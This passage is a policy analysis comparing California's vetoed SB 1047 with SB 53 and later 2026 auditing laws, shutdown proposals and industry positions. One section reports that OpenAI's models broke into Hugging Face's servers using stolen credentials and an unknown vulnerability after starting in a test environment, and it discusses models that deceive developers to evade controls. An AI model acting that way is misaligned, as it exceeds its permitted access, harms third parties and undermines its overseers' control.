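Both sides told Newsom that the public agreed with them. In the California Chamber of Commerce's poll of 9–12 August, 28 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the question, which stated that "small startup companies" might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that the bill might drive jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or any argument for the bill. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

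The supporters' polls had the opposite result. David Binder Research, working for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, found 77 percent support in May, which rose to 82 percent after people heard about the bill's main provisions. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59 percent support in July. Its question presented arguments from both sides, but it introduced the bill as a law about safety tests and liability for companies that "did not take appropriate precautions" (AIPI, 2024), a phrase that invites agreement.

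AIPI and Dean Ball, the critic who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, together wrote the fairest question, for a poll of 1,018 likely voters on 13–14 September. They described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. They then gave the opponents' fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

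Wording also affected answers about who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the state. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to lead and 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Most respondents had probably thought little about SB 1047 before the interview, so even the joint poll measures a first reaction to a short description. Its results still contradict the Chamber's claim that voters opposed the bill.

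### Reactions and the new expert group

Investors celebrated the veto most openly. Roll Call reports that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth, and freedom to compute". *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) reports that Garry Tan of Y Combinator said he was grateful, and that Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor, promised to work with the governor on a regulatory framework. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla objected to the bill's wording but was not against regulating AI.

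Anthropic at least mildly regretted the veto. KQED's *California Blinks* quotes a post in which its co-founder Jack Clark called the final bill "not perfect" but "a promising first step". The post was more favorable to the bill than the company's letter to Newsom, but it came too late to influence him. Wiener called the veto a setback and said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

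On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor, 2024) describes their task as analysing the capabilities and risks of frontier models, to supply the evidence Newsom had found missing from the bill. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and legislators drew on its work for SB 53 in 2025.

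Li's appointment was controversial because she had opposed the bill and a16z had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to have outspoken opponents design safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to design them without people who build AI, and that large companies had conflicts of interest too. Her expertise was a good reason to include her, but the group's independence would have been easier to trust if Newsom had also named one of the prominent researchers who supported the bill.

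Newsom also cited the AI bills he had signed in the previous month, 17 by his office's count. Most concerned deepfakes, privacy, health care or labels for AI-generated content. One, SB 896, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to study threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including events with mass casualties. None made developers test models for such dangers before releasing them.

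### How much the companies influenced Newsom

The companies' access to Newsom is well documented. The American Prospect reports that Y Combinator's lobbyist had close ties to him and that a16z's lobbyist was his friend Jason Kinney. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in breach of the state's pandemic rules. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's eldest child. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall vote.

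Lobbying totals are less informative because they cover other policies as well as SB 1047. Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California on dozens of policies, including SB 1047, in the first half of 2024. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter, according to CalMatters (2024). Contributions to members of Congress are just as hard to interpret. The American Prospect counted $2.7 million from leading AI companies, their investors and their employees among the largest contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna over their careers, but all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where those companies were also major employers.

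The claim that these contacts decided the veto is an inference. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to an industry "pressure campaign", and a former Wiener aide told White and Korte that a politician with presidential ambitions would be afraid to anger technology donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom may have chosen the safer course when he could not predict the bill's effects. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress denied that the governor was too close to the industry, though he had an interest in denying it.

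The timing suggests that the companies had a more modest influence on the veto. Newsom warned against over-regulation in May, before Meta, Y Combinator or OpenAI published letters opposing the bill. The campaign did not create his doubts, though it may have strengthened them and it gave him political cover. That year he also signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google and Meta.

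The veto message is weaker evidence in either direction. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument and ignored Meta's, which would be surprising if he had written the message to please them. But a politician's public reasons can differ from his private ones, and both companies got the result they wanted.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while SB 1047 went through the legislature. In contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to a bill about driverless trucks, which he vetoed the same weekend as SB 1047. If size and cost had been the only obstacle to SB 1047, Newsom could have asked for a different threshold while legislators were still able to change it.

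## How the companies' objections fared under the 2025 law SB 53

The expert group that Newsom appointed on the day of the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. It found that evidence linking AI models to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom had asked for this kind of evidence in his veto message. The group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener based his new bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on its advice.

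Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would also encourage innovation. SB 53 covers much the same companies as SB 1047 but requires less of them, so some of the predictions that opponents made in 2024 can be tested against it.

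### The two texts compared

Both measures use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 1047 also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million, while SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan similar to the safety and security protocol (SSP) in SB 1047. Smaller developers must publish a basic report on each model above the computing threshold, including the languages it supports and its intended uses.

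The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53* (2025). The table compares the two bills with what Anthropic requested in July 2024.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published; had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published; the company chooses its precautions | The same as SB 53 |
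| Unredacted plan | Attorney General could request it | Company keeps it for five years | The same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Direct employees, and only for reports about the plan |
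| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | No request |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | No new liability | Quality of the plan a factor |
| Fines | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent; only after harm or for an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed | Before harm, only over missing or ignored plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe |
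| Full shutdown | Developer had to be capable of it | No duty | No request |

SB 53 also has no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its fines do not depend on harm. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test a model for help with biological weapons, then releases the model without running the test. Nobody is hurt and no threat is imminent. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the test but could not have fined the company. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine for the broken promise, but the law does not provide for a court order to make the company run the test.

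The fine under SB 53 is small, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million for a $1 billion training run. A company can also avoid the SB 53 fine by promising little. The committee explained that the law sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits in June 2026.

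Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered models based on their size and cost. SB 53, which he signed, covers them based on computing power and the developer's revenue, so it also leaves out the small, specialised models he had worried about. The Department of Technology can recommend better definitions to the legislature each year from 2027, but it cannot change them itself.

### What legislators removed during 2025

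The summer version of SB 53 was stronger than the one that passed. The committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes amendments that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. That version would also have protected contractors who reported dangers and made companies publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally.

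By September legislators had removed the audits and the protection for contractors. Companies had to send only summaries of their internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators strengthened one provision by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that made a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

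Without the audits, the "verify" part of "trust, but verify" is weaker. The state can check whether a company follows its published framework only if it learns what the company is doing from the company's own reports, an employee or an investigation.

### Half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had wanted in July 2024. Each company decides what its safety plan contains, the state enforces honesty about that plan, and the law creates no new regulator like the Frontier Model Division. SB 53 also meets several of Anthropic's smaller requests. It requires no identity checks for cloud customers, has no open-ended category of harm, and excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which is close to the military and intelligence exemption Anthropic had requested. Its whistleblower clause is broader than Anthropic wanted, since some employees can report a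 catastrophic danger even if it breaks no rule.

SB 53 omits the other half of Anthropic's deterrence approach, which was liability for a defective plan after a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Victims can still sue for negligence and use a published framework as evidence, but the law does not require courts to consider the framework's quality.

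This omission matters by Anthropic's own reasoning, because Amodei warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone would not prevent very weak plans. SB 53 adds a fine for companies that break their promises, but not for making inadequate ones.

Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway on 8 September 2025. The main lesson it drew from SB 1047 was that disclosure worked better than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Calling SB 1047 "prescriptive" was as much of an exaggeration as it had been in 2024. Anthropic argued more convincingly that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a common duty to disclose would reduce that temptation.

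Anthropic also still wanted three improvements. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. In 2024 it had asked for less detail in test plans and for thresholds that the state could only raise. None of the three improvements concerned liability. Anthropic may have thought legislators would not accept it so soon after the veto, but it gave no reason in its endorsement.

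### What OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted

The committee's September register of positions listed Anthropic but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) nevertheless described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it joined a parallel system such as the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 met part of this request. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed this option when Newsom signed the law.

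A Meta spokesperson called the signed law a positive step towards balanced regulation, whereas in 2024 one of the company's policy managers had thought SB 1047 almost impossible to fix. SB 53 left out most of what Meta had objected to, which explains the change. The law requires a developer of open-weight models to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, but does not forbid it to release a model because of what others might do with altered copies.

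Google's objections are harder to trace. TechNet, to which Google belonged in 2024, signed a letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The letter may not fully reflect Google's views, since Anthropic, another TechNet member, endorsed the bill.

The three associations repeated two of their objections to SB 1047. They wrote that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also wanted an explicit statement that developers had no duties over models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The first objection had gained support from Newsom's expert group, which also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

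The associations' other complaints suggest that a milder bill would not have satisfied them. They found the reporting deadline inflexible even after legislators extended it to 15 days. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. That grace period would be reasonable for a missing signature or a late upload, but it would remove much of a company's reason to run a promised safety test on time.

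Anthropic's view of federal regulation hardly changed between the two bills. It preferred a national law but wrote in 2025 that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI's position changed the most and the trade associations' the least. In 2024 OpenAI asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, but in 2026 it accepted similar state laws.

### The predictions of 2024

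OpenAI, a16z and others had predicted that regulation would drive AI developers out of California. When Newsom signed SB 53, many of the companies it covered had their headquarters in the state (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). Nearly eleven months after the law took effect, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article published by Lost Coast Outpost, still described California as home to some of the largest AI companies in the world. OpenAI also asked the state for stricter rules that summer, which suggests it was not planning to leave to avoid them.

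Opponents had also feared that developers would keep models out of California, but developers continued to release new flagship models in 2026. The most striking interruption was federal: the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A single national regulator would spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state, but it can also suspend a model everywhere at once.

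The record on open-weight models is more mixed. Ion Stoica expected SB 1047 to give foreign developers the lead in open models, but Chinese developers took the lead without it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind.

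SB 53 is also unlikely to have caused American companies to pull back from open releases. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed it, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. American companies had not stopped open releases altogether, as Ergo shows.

These results are little evidence of whether Meta was right about SB 1047, because SB 53 contains none of the clauses that might have led Meta's lawyers to advise against a release. SB 53 is a better test of the claim that developers would have great difficulty describing their safety practices. Even xAI, which had missed its own deadlines, had a framework in place when the law took effect. The absence of an exodus under a law with $1 million fines is only weak evidence about a law with $100 million fines, compulsory audits and court orders.

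Anjney Midha of a16z warned that California would set a precedent for other states. This has largely come true, as New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws. The text that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline, so this difference is less of a burden than contradictory rules would be.

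### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models tested SB 53 in practice. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The trade groups' 2024 claim that the harms were "entirely theoretical" is now hard to defend, although the attack caused far less than the $500 million in damage that SB 1047 used as a threshold.

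SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack might well have met the broader definition in the July 2025 version of the bill, which included loss of control that damaged property or financial interests, but legislators narrowed that definition less than a year before the attack.

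SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report, because it covered models that acted on their own outside a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But its ban on using dangerous models might not have applied, because it made an exception for evaluation and the break-in began in a test environment.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accused it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its new safeguards and published reports.

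Bonta asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he called risky. SB 53's civil penalty could not do either. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a court order under a law written for frontier models. Companies and investors complained in 2024 that SB 1047's terms were vague, but public nuisance law is vaguer. The veto left the state relying on general laws like it.

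### Independent auditing returns

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 813*, called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up the register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law.

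Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 restores the audits that SB 1047 would have required. McNerney's office described SB 813 as a voluntary framework, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described both laws in similar terms. The two laws do provide for auditing standards before any audits become mandatory, which SB 1047 would not have done.

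OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Two years earlier it had opposed a bill with compulsory audits, but supporting a voluntary system committed it to little. Its call for binding national requirements was a greater commitment, closer to Altman's 2023 testimony than to the company's 2024 letter. The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws because California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, the same argument trade associations had made against SB 1047.

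Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety rules. Some of the ideas, including a "kill switch", came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not itself impose a shutdown requirement (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The state was also considering whether to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

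The recommendations arrived on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones as safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training and deployment, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost also lists whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports.

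Some of these proposals go further than SB 1047, which would have set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and under which the Attorney General would have needed a court order to stop a model. But the proposed power to stop a model, like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, could not reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.

The experts also wanted the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. SB 1047 would have had this weakness too, because it let each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

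Tino Cuéllar, by then Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. He had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53. The recommendations are not law, and legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a federal bill in Congress that stayed close to its July 2024 position on when a government may act before a catastrophe. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence.

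Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had accepted in 2024 and 2025 that California should not wait for Congress, so a broad override could have cancelled rules the company had supported.

The imminence test has the same weakness it had in 2024. If the developer has tested poorly, the government may not recognise the danger in time.

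Dario Amodei went much further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs. He also wanted to give the government the power to block risky training. He still opposed a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

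| Subject | Anthropic, July 2024 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may step in before harm | Missing or ignored plan, false statements, imminent catastrophe | To block a model, only for imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block risky training |
| Outside checks | No request for compulsory audits | Evaluators without licences | Compulsory testing and evaluators inside labs |
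| Level of government | California | Federal, overriding some state laws | Federal |

The power to block training would go further than anything in SB 1047, which required a safety plan before training but no approval. In August 2024, Amodei had objected even to court orders issued before any harm had occurred. But he had also told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and he made his November proposals about two years and three months later. The change fits that timetable, but he had also assumed that the industry would have established best practices by then, and the break-ins of 2026 make it hard to argue that it had.

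Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could afford compulsory testing more easily than a smaller rival could. But a power to block training would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.
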